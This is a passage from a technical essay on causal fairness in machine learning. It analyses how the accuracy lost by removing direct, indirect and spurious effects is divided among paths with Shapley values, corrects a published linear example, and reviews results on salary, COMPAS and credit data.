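Counterfactual fairness does not remove spurious effects. Kusner and colleagues argue that if this seems wrong in some case, the list of protected attributes is probably too short. For example, someone who protects a person's race should also protect the mother's race, which is one of its causes.

Silva (2024), one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness, defends this position in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He stresses that counterfactual fairness never required protecting the causes of a protected attribute, and that choosing what to protect is a value judgement. He also separates predictions from decisions. For example, a university could predict applicants' grades and then reserve places for students from certain backgrounds, without building that goal into the prediction.

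There is a strong case for leaving the spurious effect that comes from age in an intensive care risk score. A score that ignored age would underestimate the risk to older patients of every ethnicity and, based on the figures above, could also widen the gap in predicted risk between Indigenous and other patients.

The case for removing spurious effects is based on outcomes. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) describe demographic parity as the natural choice for someone who judges by consequences and cares about equity between groups. Under parity, a gap that comes from postcode counts like any other. They acknowledge the criticism that parity can allow blatantly unfair treatment of individuals. Disparate impact law also starts from the unequal results of a neutral practice.

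Plečko and Bareinboim let the designer choose which effects to remove. In their COMPAS example, a hypothetical team removes the direct and spurious effects of race but keeps the effect through prior offences, although removing the spurious effect alone lowers AUROC by about 6%. Counterfactual fairness would instead allow the use of age, a background factor, and forbid the influence of race through prior offences.

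The framework can also treat each confounder as a separate path, so a lender could remove the effect of postcode and keep that of age. This seems to fit the dispute better than a single rule for all background factors, because the historical objection to postcode doesn't apply to age.

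## Dividing the total loss among the paths

Removing several effects from a predictor gives one figure for the accuracy lost. A court or regulator may need to know how much of the loss comes from each path, because business necessity is a claim about a particular practice, such as basing pay on education. In a paper from the 2025 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Plečko and Bareinboim divide the loss by fitting a separate predictor for every possible set of removed effects, then averaging each effect's contribution over the orders in which a designer could remove them.

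### The causally fair predictor

Let S be the set of effects to remove. The causally fair predictor Ŷ_S is the function f of X, Z and W that has the lowest average loss and also meets these conditions:

- NDE(f) = 0 if S contains the direct effect, otherwise NDE(f) = NDE(Y);
- NIE(f) = 0 if S contains the indirect effect, otherwise NIE(f) = NIE(Y);
- for each group, the spurious effect of f is 0 if S contains the spurious effect, otherwise it equals that of Y.

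Earlier methods, including Nabi and Shpitser's, constrained only the forbidden paths. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) introduced the requirement that permitted effects keep their real size. Plečko and Bareinboim began with demographic parity and predictive parity, which conflict whenever the outcome depends on the attribute. Predictive parity requires that people with the same prediction have the same average outcome in both groups. The unconstrained predictor satisfies it because it reproduces everything that X contributes to Y. They apply the idea of demographic parity to the forbidden paths and that of predictive parity to the permitted ones.

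The requirement also prevents proxies from gaining influence, as W did in the linear example, where dropping X and refitting raised the effect through W from 1 to 1.2. In *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) found that leading fair-learning methods can cause this kind of shift, which they call induced discrimination. They likewise propose removing the protected attribute's influence while preserving that of the other features.

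Holding permitted effects fixed can reduce accuracy further. In the linear example, when the indirect effect was removed on average, this requirement raised the loss from 0.29 to 0.54. It doesn't change the loss from removing all the effects, since no permitted effects are left. Under squared error, it also doesn't change the loss of the unconstrained predictor, because that predictor already has the same effects as the outcome. The requirement therefore changes only the predictors that remove some effects but not all, which changes how the total loss is divided among the paths.

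In return, the change in the group gap no longer depends on what else the designer has removed. Each effect that makes up the gap is now either zero or its original size, so removing the direct effect always changes the gap by −NDE(Y). If permitted effects could vary, removing the average direct effect in the linear example would narrow the gap by 0.54 if done first, and by 2 if done after removing the indirect effect. On salary and recidivism records, Plečko and Bareinboim found no statistically significant difference between the measured changes in the gap and those calculated from the effects. The two would be identical for perfectly constrained predictors.

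### Steps that add up to the total

The path-specific excess loss is the increase in loss from one set of removed effects, S, to a larger one, S′:

loss(S → S′) = E[L(Ŷ_S′, Y)] − E[L(Ŷ_S, Y)]

The total excess loss is the increase from removing nothing to removing the direct, indirect and spurious effects. If we remove them in that order and write ℓ for the average loss of each predictor, the steps are

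[ℓ(direct) − ℓ(none)] + [ℓ(direct, indirect) − ℓ(direct)] + [ℓ(all) − ℓ(direct, indirect)]

Each intermediate loss appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except ℓ(all) − ℓ(none). The cancellation requires only a single number for each predictor, so it holds whether the loss is root mean squared error or 1 − AUROC.

The same cancellation happens in any order, but the individual steps differ. The linear example has no confounders, so there are only two effects to remove. If we ignore W to remove the indirect effect, the predictors have these losses:

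| Effects removed | Predictor | Group gap | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | X + W | 2 | 0 |
| Direct | W + 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Indirect | X + 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Removing the direct effect first adds 0.25 to the total loss, and then removing the indirect effect adds 1.75. In the opposite order, removing the indirect effect adds 1.25 and removing the direct effect adds 0.75. Removing the direct effect therefore adds three times as much loss when it is done last, although the effect removed is 1 in both orders.

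The loss from removing both effects is 0.5 greater than the sum of the losses from removing each alone. This extra 0.5 arises only when both are removed, so all of it is attributed to whichever effect is removed second.

Plečko and Bareinboim average each effect's contribution over all the orders. The direct effect accounts for (0.25 + 0.75)/2 = 0.5 and the indirect effect for (1.75 + 1.25)/2 = 1.5, which again add up to 2. Each effect is assigned half of the shared 0.5. They prove that these averages are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members according to what each adds.

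With three effects, there are eight predictors and six orders in which to remove them. Each effect comes first in two orders and last in two, so its first and last steps each have a weight of one third. Its two possible middle steps each have a weight of one sixth. Giving all four steps equal weight would produce parts that don't always add up to the total loss.

### The fairness-utility ratio

To summarise what each path offers in return for the lost accuracy, Plečko and Bareinboim divide the average change in the group gap by the average excess loss:

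fairness-utility ratio = average change in the group gap / average excess loss

In the linear example, removing either effect changes the gap by −1. Dividing this change by the added error gives −1/0.5 = −2 for the direct effect and −1/1.5 ≈ −0.67 for the indirect effect, so removing the direct effect narrows the gap three times as much per unit of added error.

These figures depend on how we remove the indirect effect. If we correct W instead of ignoring it, removing the indirect effect alone raises the loss by 0.25, and removing both effects raises it by 1. Removing either effect then adds 0.25 to the loss if we remove it first and 0.75 if we remove it second. The averages are both 0.5, and the ratios are both −2.

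| | W ignored | Effects zero only on average | W corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct first, then indirect | 0.25, 1.75 | 0.25, 1.04 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| Indirect first, then direct | 1.25, 0.75 | 0.54, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| Average for the direct effect | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average for the indirect effect | 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| Ratio for the direct effect | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Ratio for the indirect effect | −0.67 | −1.26 | −2 |

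The middle column follows Plečko and Bareinboim's definition without restricting the predictor to a linear function. The corrected-mediator column uses a different definition of removal, under which the natural effects need not be zero. All of the variation in the table comes from the indirect effect. Its average falls from 1.5 to 0.5 as the method keeps more of the individual differences in experience, so a high figure for the indirect path may partly reflect a method that discards more of those differences than necessary.

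The ratio also depends on the measure of loss. With root mean squared error, the direct effect accounts for about 0.18 and the indirect effect for 0.56, and the ratios become −5.7 and −1.8. With mean squared error, the ratio also depends on the units of Y. If we double every value of Y and refit, the gap doubles but the loss quadruples, which halves the ratio. Comparing ratios between paths in one dataset avoids this problem, but comparing them between datasets may not.

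### A correction to the published example

Plečko and Bareinboim introduce the method with a linear example, but their formulas for it contain errors. In their model, X directly raises Y by α and raises W by β. Each unit of W raises Y by γ, and the noise in W has variance σ².

Part of the difference from the figures above comes only from the set-up, since removing the direct effect raises the loss by α²/2 without an intercept and by α²/4 with one.

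The error is in the loss from removing both effects, which requires the average of X times W. The appendix multiplies the average of X by the average of W, as if the two were uncorrelated. This gives β/4. But W contains βX, so the correct average is β/2. The slip halves the cross term, from αβγ to αβγ/2. The corrected expression is

total excess loss = (α + βγ)²/2 + γ²σ²

With every coefficient and variance equal to 1, this is 3, while the published formula gives 2.5. Removing the direct effect first costs α²/2, and removing the indirect effect next costs β²γ²/2 + αβγ + γ²σ². The gap changes by −α and then by −βγ, so for this order the ratios are

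direct: −2/α

indirect: −2βγ / (β²γ² + 2αβγ + 2γ²σ²)

These are −2 and −0.4 when all parameters equal 1. The conference paper has −1/α for the direct effect, which does not follow even from its own loss of α²/2. For the indirect effect, it has −α in the numerator and αβγ instead of 2αβγ in the denominator. With the same parameter values, its formulas give −1 and −0.25. A version that Plečko and Bareinboim released in May 2024 has the correct numerator for the indirect effect but the same errors elsewhere.

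Both versions calculate these ratios for a single order, although the general definition averages over orders. Without an intercept, the direct effect has an average of 1 and a ratio of −1, and the indirect effect has an average of 2 and a ratio of −0.5. None of this affects the proof that the steps add up, or the results on real data, which come from fitted predictors rather than these formulas.

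### Training the predictors

For real records, Plečko and Bareinboim train a neural network to minimise

average loss + λ × (sum of the squared violations)

There are four violations, one for the direct effect, one for the indirect effect, and one for the spurious effect in each group. Each violation is the difference between an effect in the network's predictions and the target for that effect. The target is zero if the effect is forbidden, and its value in the real outcome if it is permitted. The network may violate the constraints on new data if λ is too small, and training gives too little weight to accuracy if λ is too large.

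They choose λ by binary search:

1. Split the records into a training set and an evaluation set, and start with a range for λ from 0 to some large number.
2. Train a network with λ at the midpoint of the range.
3. Estimate the four effects on the evaluation set and test whether each differs from its target.
4. If any test detects a difference, continue with the upper half of the range. Otherwise, continue with the lower half.
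5. Repeat from step 2 until the range is narrower than a chosen precision.

For example, narrowing λ from a range of 0 to 1,000 to within 1 takes ten rounds. The networks in the paper are small, with two hidden layers of 16 units, and training uses five random starts to reduce the risk of a poor fit. As published, the procedure returns the last network it trained, even if that network failed a test. If the final range is narrow, that network's λ is at least close to one that passed.

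Test errors can lead the search to set λ too high or too low. If every constraint held exactly and the four tests were independent, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one would indicate a violation about 19% of the time, and the search would raise λ unnecessarily. A test can also miss a real violation. Suppose that in the linear example a direct effect of 0.1 remains, and the evaluation set is small enough to give the estimate a standard error of 0.05. The test would miss the effect about half the time. The measured loss would then be only 81% of the loss from full removal, because the cost grows with the square of the fraction removed.

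A test may be unable to detect even a pronounced disparity for a very small group, as *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out for demographic parity. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) develops separate procedures for audits that mainly avoid false accusations and audits that mainly avoid missed violations. The tests in the binary search suit the first kind of audit, because a constraint passes unless the data provide evidence against it. Missed violations seem the more serious problem when the goal is to measure the accuracy lost by actually removing an effect. One remedy would be to require evidence that each remaining violation is below a stated tolerance.

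### More than three paths

A designer may want separate figures for education and family status, or for age and nationality. Plečko and Bareinboim extend the method to any number m of paths. These could be the direct path, one path for each confounder and one for each mediator. The definition of the fair predictor, the penalty and the averages still apply, with one target for each path.

With m paths, there are 2^m predictors, since each path is either removed or kept, and m! (m × (m − 1) × … × 1) orders in which to remove the paths. The salary example has three confounders and three groups of mediators, which make seven paths with the direct effect. Dividing the loss among all seven would take 128 predictors, and there are 5,040 possible orders of removal. With ten rounds of search and five random starts each, training the predictors would take 6,400 runs. Twenty paths would require more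 than a million predictors.

The usual shortcut for Shapley values is to average over a random sample of orders. With 20 paths, 100 random orders require at most 1,902 different predictors. The averages then have sampling error as well as the error from training each network.

More paths also mean more tests at each round of the search. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 40%. The designer could make each test stricter to compensate, but would then miss more real violations.

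### What the averaging assumes

The Shapley value is the only way to divide a total that satisfies four axioms, which *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) sets out in general form. Here, three of them require that the shares add up to the total loss, that two effects which always add the same loss get equal shares, and that an effect which never adds loss gets nothing. The fourth, linearity, requires that if we add two measures of loss, each effect's share is the sum of its shares under the two measures.

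The orders do not have to be weighted equally. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, object that equal weighting implicitly treats the contributors as interchangeable, and they propose a version that can rule out some orders and give more weight to others. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops the symmetry axiom so that the weights can reflect causal knowledge, for example by using only orders in which causes come before their effects. *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (2021) suggests the same restriction for dividing a group disparity among causal paths.

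Causal knowledge doesn't provide an obvious order in Plečko and Bareinboim's method, because the contributors are constraints that a designer can impose in any order, but the law might. If an employer has to remove the direct effect in any case, the relevant increases in loss in the linear example are 0.25 for the direct effect and 1.75 for also removing the indirect effect, rather than the averages of 0.5 and 1.5. Three quarters of the direct effect's average comes from removing that effect from X + 0.5. Few employers would consider using this predictor, which doesn't take experience into account but still sets higher pay for one group.

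Averaging can hide a first step that adds very little loss. Suppose the gap of 2 consists of 0.2 from the direct effect and 1.8 from the effect through W. Removing the direct effect first increases the loss by only 0.01, so the ratio for that step is −20. Removing it last increases the loss by 0.19, so the ratio is about −1.05. The overall ratio is −2, the same as when the direct effect was five times as large. Plečko and Bareinboim show that the overall ratio is an average of the ratios for the individual steps, weighted by their losses, so removing the direct effect last has 95% of the weight here. In any linear example of this kind, with equal groups and an intercept, the overall ratio for the direct effect is −4 divided by the whole group gap, however much of that gap is direct.

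### When the ratio breaks down

The ratio of the change in the gap to the loss is unstable when the loss is close to zero. If removing an effect changes the gap by −0.05, an estimated loss of 0.004 gives a ratio of −12.5, while an estimate of 0.0005 gives −100. The difference between these two estimates could easily be due to chance. The ratio is especially unstable for direct effects, since removing them often causes little loss.

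If the average loss is exactly zero, the conference paper sets the ratio to 0. This is convenient for an effect that doesn't exist, since there is nothing to remove. But narrowing the gap with no average loss would be the best possible result, and a path whose removal does this gets the same value as one whose removal achieves nothing.

The average can also be zero because the steps cancel. If the linear example becomes Y = X − W + noise, so that experience lowers the outcome, the direct effect adds 1 to the gap and the effect through W subtracts 1, so the gap is 0. With W ignored, removing the direct effect raises the loss by 0.25, removing the indirect effect raises it by 1.25, and removing both raises it by 1. Removing the direct effect after the indirect effect therefore lowers the loss by 0.25. This happens because the predictor without an indirect effect must still have a direct effect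 of 1, even though nothing now offsets it. The direct effect's average loss and ratio are both 0, although removing it changes the gap by −1 in either order.

The change in the gap is also hard to interpret from its sign alone. It is negative when removing an effect lowers group 1's average relative to group 0's, which usually narrows the gap if group 1 was ahead but widens it if group 1 was behind. Cost-effectiveness ratios in health economics, which divide a treatment's extra cost by its extra benefit, have a similar problem. *Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* notes that a negative ratio is hard to interpret because it may come from lower costs or from a worse outcome.

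Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, found unstable ratios in a study of the effect of gender on deaths among 299 heart-failure patients. With a causal diagram based on a medical expert's advice, the ratio was negative for the direct effect and positive for the indirect and spurious effects. With a diagram an algorithm inferred from the data, it was strongly negative for the spurious effect and close to zero for the other two. The two diagrams classify most variables differently, which explains some of the change. But the direct and indirect effects estimated with the expert's diagram also had standard deviations of more than 39 percentage points, so even their signs were uncertain.

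*Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events* recommends examining costs and effects jointly, instead of relying on their ratio alone, when the ratio's denominator is near zero. Plečko and Bareinboim's plots allow this for fairness by showing the group gap against the excess loss, with one point for each predictor. In the original linear example with W ignored, the predictor without a direct effect and the one without an indirect effect both have a gap of 1, but their losses are 0.25 and 1.25. The plot shows this fivefold difference, while the averaged ratios of −2 and −0.67 differ only by a factor of three.

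## Losses measured on salary, recidivism and credit data

Plečko and Bareinboim applied their decomposition to three public datasets. In each, they compared two groups.

| | Census salaries | COMPAS | UCI Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected attribute | Sex | Race (white or non-white) | Sex |
| Confounders | Age, race, nationality | Sex, age | Age |
| Mediators | Marital and family status, education, information about the job | Juvenile offences, prior offences, degree of the charge | Marital status, education, employment, financial history |
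| Outcome | Logarithm of yearly salary | Reoffending within two years | Defaulting on a payment |
| Measure of loss | Root mean squared error | 1 − AUROC | 1 − AUROC |

The salary records come from the US Census Bureau's 2018 data, and the COMPAS records from Broward County, Florida. The University of California, Irvine, distributes UCI Credit, a set of credit card records from Taiwan. Plečko and Bareinboim date it to 2018, but the repository entry they cite is from 2016 and the payments are from 2005.

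Their graphs show the loss for each step of removal, rounded to two decimals. The table below shows the loss from removing each effect first, the loss from removing it last, and the average over all orders, calculated from those rounded steps. A negative change means the gap narrows.

| Effect removed | Loss if first | Loss if last | Average loss | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries: direct | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.003 | −0.20 |
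| Salaries: indirect | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.068 | −0.15 |
| Salaries: spurious | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.028 | +0.06 |
| COMPAS: direct | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.015 | +0.01 |
| COMPAS: indirect | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.113 | −0.05 |
| COMPAS: spurious | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.053 | −0.03 |
| Credit: direct | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.00 |
| Credit: indirect | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.047 | −0.015 |
| Credit: spurious | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.00 |

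The signs of the gap here are the reverse of those in the published salary graph, because the graph fits the paper's text only if it plots women's average minus men's.

### Salaries

The three changes imply an original gap of 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.29 in the logarithm of salary. If these are natural logarithms, men's typical salary is about a third higher than women's. Removing the direct effect closes about two thirds of the gap and hardly changes the error.

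This loss is about as large as the theory predicts. Removing a direct effect of Δ raises the mean squared error by at most Δ²/4, which is 0.01 for the effect of 0.20 here. If the unconstrained root mean squared error is at least 0.5, so that predictions are typically off by a factor of 1.6 or more, it rises by at most 0.01. A direct effect of 0.20 matters a great deal for the gap between men and women but is small compared with the spread of individual salaries.

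Removing the indirect effect causes the largest loss, although it narrows the gap by less. Under the same assumption, an increase of 0.07 in the root mean squared error means an increase of at least 0.075 in the mean squared error. Differences between the sexes account for at most 0.15²/4, or about 0.006, of this increase, so more than 90% of the loss comes from differences among people of the same sex. Education and type of job explain much of why one woman earns more than another, and the constrained predictor can make less use of them.

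Removing the spurious effect widens the gap, so age, race and nationality together must slightly favour women in these records. It also reduces accuracy, because these attributes help predict salaries within each sex.

The direct effect has by far the best fairness-utility ratio. The ratio for the indirect effect is about −2.2. The rounded figures give −60 for the direct effect, but the loss is so close to zero that the unrounded ratio could as easily be −24 or far larger in magnitude.

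### Recidivism

On COMPAS, Plečko and Bareinboim report that removing the indirect effect lowers AUROC by about 12% on average and removing the spurious effect lowers it by about 6%, while removing the direct effect causes a negligible loss. These percentages are absolute differences in AUROC, so a 12% loss is a fall of 0.12.

Removing all three effects lowers AUROC by about 0.15. Models for these records usually reach about 0.7, and guessing gives 0.5, so the predictor loses about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Most of the information that predicts reoffending in this dataset comes from mediators, mainly the number of prior offences, and confounders, mainly age.

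Age and prior offences overlap as predictors, so each can partly make up for a restriction on the other. Removing the indirect effect, which restricts the use of prior offences, lowers AUROC by 0.10 if the predictor can still use age freely, but by 0.15 if the spurious effect is already gone. Removing the spurious effect, which restricts the use of age, lowers AUROC by 0.04 if done first and by 0.09 if the indirect effect is already gone.

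The direct effect of race is about one percentage point and favours non-white defendants, since removing it slightly widens the racial gap. The effect is so small that removing it barely affects accuracy. In Nabi and Shpitser's earlier test, however, removing the direct effect of race lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Their only mediator was prior convictions, so some of the effect they counted as direct may run through juvenile offences or the degree of the charge.

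The COMPAS graph shows a loss of 0.19 for the predictor without indirect and spurious effects, but only 0.15 when the direct effect is removed as well. One of these figures can't be right, because the two predictors differ only in whether the average direct effect is one percentage point or zero. Shifting each group's scores very slightly in the better predictor would satisfy the other set of constraints with nearly the same AUROC. The extra 0.04 must come from imperfect training or chance, and it is almost as large as the whole average loss for the spurious effect.

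On the published averages, removing the spurious effect narrows the gap by about 0.5 points for each point of AUROC lost, and removing the indirect effect narrows it by about 0.4. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that the spurious effect has the best ratio. If we assign the suspicious predictor a loss of 0.15, the ratios become 0.64 and 0.47. The spurious effect still has the higher ratio, but the difference remains small given the size of the errors in these figures.

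### Credit default

On UCI Credit, removing the indirect effect causes a loss of about 5% of AUROC and changes the gap by 1.5 percentage points. For the direct and spurious effects, both the loss and the change in the gap are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The eight predictors form two clusters with similar performance within each, the four that keep the indirect effect and the four that remove it.

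The mediators here include the customer's financial history, which is presumably the best predictor of future default. Sex is only weakly related to that history, so the loss is large relative to the gap. Under the formula for removing an indirect effect on average, Δ² · P(X = 1)/χ², the loss grows as the groups become more similar. If Δ = 0.015, the groups are equal in size and the mediators are treated as a single normally distributed score, the mean squared error rises by only 0.0004 when men's and women's average scores differ by half a standard deviation, but by 0.011 when they differ by a tenth. The measured loss suggests that the groups are very similar, though a network that discards more information than necessary would also produce such a loss.

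The constraint applies only on average, so the predictor can still use much of the information in the mediators and lose only 0.05 in AUROC. Without the mediators, it would have only age and sex, which are weak predictors of default.

Removing the direct effect loses little accuracy on all three datasets, but for different reasons. On COMPAS and UCI Credit, the effect is close to zero, so removing it achieves almost nothing. The salary data are the only case where removing it greatly reduces the gap with a very small loss in accuracy.

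### How precise the figures are

The uncertainty bars in these analyses are standard deviations over ten bootstrap repetitions, each of which repeats the calculation on records resampled with replacement. Ten repetitions give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the results are normally distributed, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

The two published versions of the salary analysis provide another check. In the May 2024 version, the loss from removing the direct effect was 0.02 when the indirect effect had already been removed and −0.01 when the spurious effect had. Both losses are 0.00 in the conference paper. The steps for the indirect and spurious effects changed by at most 0.01, so the ranking of the losses is stable. The ratio for the direct effect is less stable. Calculated from the rounded steps, it was −120 in the first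 version, twice its later size, although the change in the gap was the same.

The networks are also very small. Plečko and Bareinboim ran each experiment in under an hour on a laptop. Other methods, such as boosted decision trees, often predict better from tabular data like this. A stronger unconstrained model might extract more information from the mediators, and so lose more accuracy when the effects are removed. Plečko and Bareinboim mention boosting but did not test it.

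Part of any measured loss comes from having limited data. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, worked out this part for a single linear model used for two groups. They define fairness as a small difference between the groups' mean squared errors, so their results do not distinguish causal paths. The model's designer weights one group's error by λ and the other's by 1 − λ, then estimates the best compromise from a sample.

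The loss from estimation has two sources. The first is noise in the outcomes, which makes the coefficients uncertain. This loss grows with the number of variables and shrinks as the samples grow. The second arises if the right coefficients differ between the two groups, because the right compromise then depends on how the inputs vary within each group, which the designer usually has to estimate too. This loss grows with the square of the distance between the groups' coefficients.

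Fallah and colleagues also show that a small overall loss can come with a larger shift between the groups. With n records, the weighted total error rises by an amount proportional to 1/n, but a single group's error can rise or fall by an amount proportional to 1/√n. For 10,000 records, 1/n is 0.0001 and 1/√n is 0.01, each multiplied by a constant that depends on the data. One group may gain from the estimation error, but the other then loses more than enough to offset that gain in the weighted total.

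Their results also imply that when the groups are similar, the designer should collect more records from the group with the larger weight, noisier outcomes or more varied inputs. When the groups need very different coefficients, roughly equal samples are better, even if the designer cares more about one group.

Estimation error matters most when the direct effect is small. In the linear example, fitting three coefficients to 1,000 records raises the mean squared error by about 3/1,000 = 0.003, while removing a direct effect of 0.1 raises it by at most 0.0025. Comparing two fitted predictors on a sample of that size could easily miss or exaggerate the loss.

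### Tests by other researchers

All three decompositions come from one team, and fairness researchers have used COMPAS and UCI Credit many times. The pattern has nevertheless started to appear as a general finding. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) states that removing direct effects often loses almost no accuracy and that constraining mediators loses more. It cites a single work for both claims, and none of the three datasets is medical.

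Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, ran a separate test on COMPAS with 1,000 bootstrap samples. They used records of Black and white defendants, 47% of whom reoffended. Their causal diagram was the same as Plečko and Bareinboim's, but they treated race, sex and age all as protected attributes. They forbade the direct path from each attribute to the prediction and allowed every path through prior offences and the charge.

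The method starts from a trained unconstrained network and adjusts it with two penalties. One pushes the prediction's sensitivity to the protected attributes towards zero. The other keeps its sensitivity to the permitted variables where it was, so that they do not become proxies for the protected attributes. Because the method measures sensitivity by derivatives, it can treat age as a continuous variable without comparing every pair of ages.

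All the constrained predictors were less accurate than the unconstrained one, most by similar amounts, so preserving the influence of the permitted variables added little to the loss here. The exception was a predictor that gave everyone the same age, sex and race, which had a poor F1 score. F1 combines precision and recall at a fixed threshold, so it depends on the general level of the predicted scores.

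This test can show a visible loss even when the direct effect of race is negligible. Age predicts reoffending well. Plečko and Bareinboim treat it as a confounder, so they count the loss from restricting it under the spurious effect, while Edström and colleagues count that loss under the direct effect of age. The same variable can fall under either effect, depending on which attributes the analyst treats as protected.

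In one of their simulations, removing a direct effect greatly increases the error. The outcome is X · Z · W plus noise, and X has an average of zero, so setting everyone's X to its average gives everyone a prediction of zero. By their equations, this raises the mean squared error by 54, while the variance of the noise is at most 25. The best predictor from Z and W alone would raise the error by only 4.8, since both variables are correlated with X and can act as proxies for it. In their linear simulation, where the contributions add up, the corresponding increases are 2 and 0.6. Removing a direct effect adds little error when the attribute shifts the outcome a little for everyone, but may add much more when the attribute changes how the other variables affect the outcome.

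Two other recent studies add no usable figure for a single path. The heart-failure estimates by Nagesh and colleagues are too uncertain, and Robertson and colleagues measured only the attribute's total effect.

### Earlier evidence on conditional parity

Before researchers could divide a loss among causal paths, they compared rules that close the whole gap between groups with rules that leave the explained part. Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders (2013), in *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making*, split the gap using an explanatory attribute, such as the department in an admissions case. They define each department's fair rate as the unweighted average of its admission rates for men and women. The explained part of the gap is the difference that would remain if each department admitted both men and women at its fair rate.

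In the Berkeley data, this explained part is 17.8 percentage points, more than the actual gap of 14.2, so the unexplained part is −3.6 points, in favour of women. The unexplained part is halfway between the two natural direct effects calculated in the first section, because the fair rates weight the two sexes equally. A method that closed the whole gap would have to favour women further within departments, which Kamiran and co-authors call reverse discrimination. They proposed changing or resampling the training records within each category to remove only the unexplained part.

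*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies et al., 2017) estimated the difference between decision rules with and without fairness constraints for Broward County. It considered a judge who detains 30% of defendants before trial and wants to prevent violent crime. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule detains everyone above a single risk threshold. Each constraint requires different thresholds for different groups, so the judge releases some riskier defendants and detains some safer ones.

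| Constraint | Increase in violent crime | Share of detainees who are low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates for Black and white defendants | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

Allowing for prior convictions cuts the increase in crime by more than half. This agrees with the COMPAS decomposition, in which the mediators account for most of the loss. The two results measure different quantities, because Corbett-Davies and co-authors studied decisions about violent crime and used no causal model. Their conditional rule also removes differences that come from age among defendants with similar records, so it is stricter than a ban on the direct effect.

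### Why some studies find no trade-off

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) reached the opposite conclusion in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety that can help only a limited number of people. They chose a separate threshold for each group so that each programme reached a similar share of the people in need in every group. This hardly changed the share of places that went to people in need.

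This constraint affects only people near the threshold. Suppose a programme has 1,000 places and the adjustment moves 40 of them from one group to another. If the people who lose a place have a 52% chance of needing help and those who gain one have a 48% chance, the programme reaches 1.6 fewer people in need on average. The scores stay the same and can still use every mediator in full.

The linear example shows that an equal-error constraint may have little in common with a path-specific one. The unconstrained predictor X + W already has a mean squared error of 1 in both groups, so requiring equal errors does not increase the error. Removing the direct effect increases it by 0.25, and ignoring W increases it by 1.25.

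Requiring equal error rates can still cause a loss, however. In the Broward County estimates, requiring equal false positive rates raised violent crime by 7%, nearly as much as requiring equal detention rates did. The loss depends on how far the thresholds have to move, which depends on how much the groups' risk distributions differ. The type of constraint explains why Rodolfa and co-authors' results are compatible with the path-specific losses, but their finding may not hold elsewhere.

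Two 2020 papers make a more theoretical case. Dutta and co-authors, in *Is there a trade-off between fairness and accuracy?*, argue that a trade-off on biased records can disappear if one measures accuracy on an ideal, unbiased distribution. Maity and co-authors, in *There is no trade-off*, show that when training data misrepresent the population in which the model will operate, a fairness constraint can correct some of the error. Plečko and Bareinboim say they directly refute such arguments, which seems too strong. Their result compares predictors with the same inputs on one set of records, while both 2020 papers measure accuracy on data other than the biased records.

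## When the measured loss misleads: biased outcomes and wrong causal models

The losses for salaries, recidivism and credit all measure how far predictions are from a recorded outcome. If employers underpaid women, the salary records contain the underpayment, and a predictor scores better by reproducing it. How a loss is split among paths also depends on a causal diagram, which may be wrong.

### Outcomes that contain discrimination

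In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) describe a company that ranks job applicants by predicted performance reviews. The company wants to know how good an employee each applicant would be, but its only records are reviews, and reviewers often mark some groups down. Fawkes and colleagues found this kind of mismatch between the recorded and the intended outcome in 69% of the benchmark datasets they checked. In 85%, the records covered only a selected part of the population, as when a bank has repayment records only for people it lent to. The organisation's own policies could influence the outcome in 85% also, as when a bank charges one group higher interest and so makes that group more likely to default.

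In the linear example, suppose that the direct effect is pay discrimination, and that without it the employer would pay out the same total based only on experience. Fair pay is then W + 0.5 + noise. Suppose also that W is a performance rating rather than years of experience, and that reviewers add one point to the rating of every member of group 1. True performance is then W − X, and pay without either kind of discrimination would be W − X + 1 + noise. The table shows the excess loss of the same predictors against actual pay and each of these two corrected versions.

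| Predictor | Recorded pay | Pay without the direct effect | Pay without the direct effect or the rating bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained: X + W | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Direct effect removed: W + 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| X dropped, W refitted: 1.2W + 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| W ignored: X + 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| W corrected: W − X + 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Both ignored: 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 |

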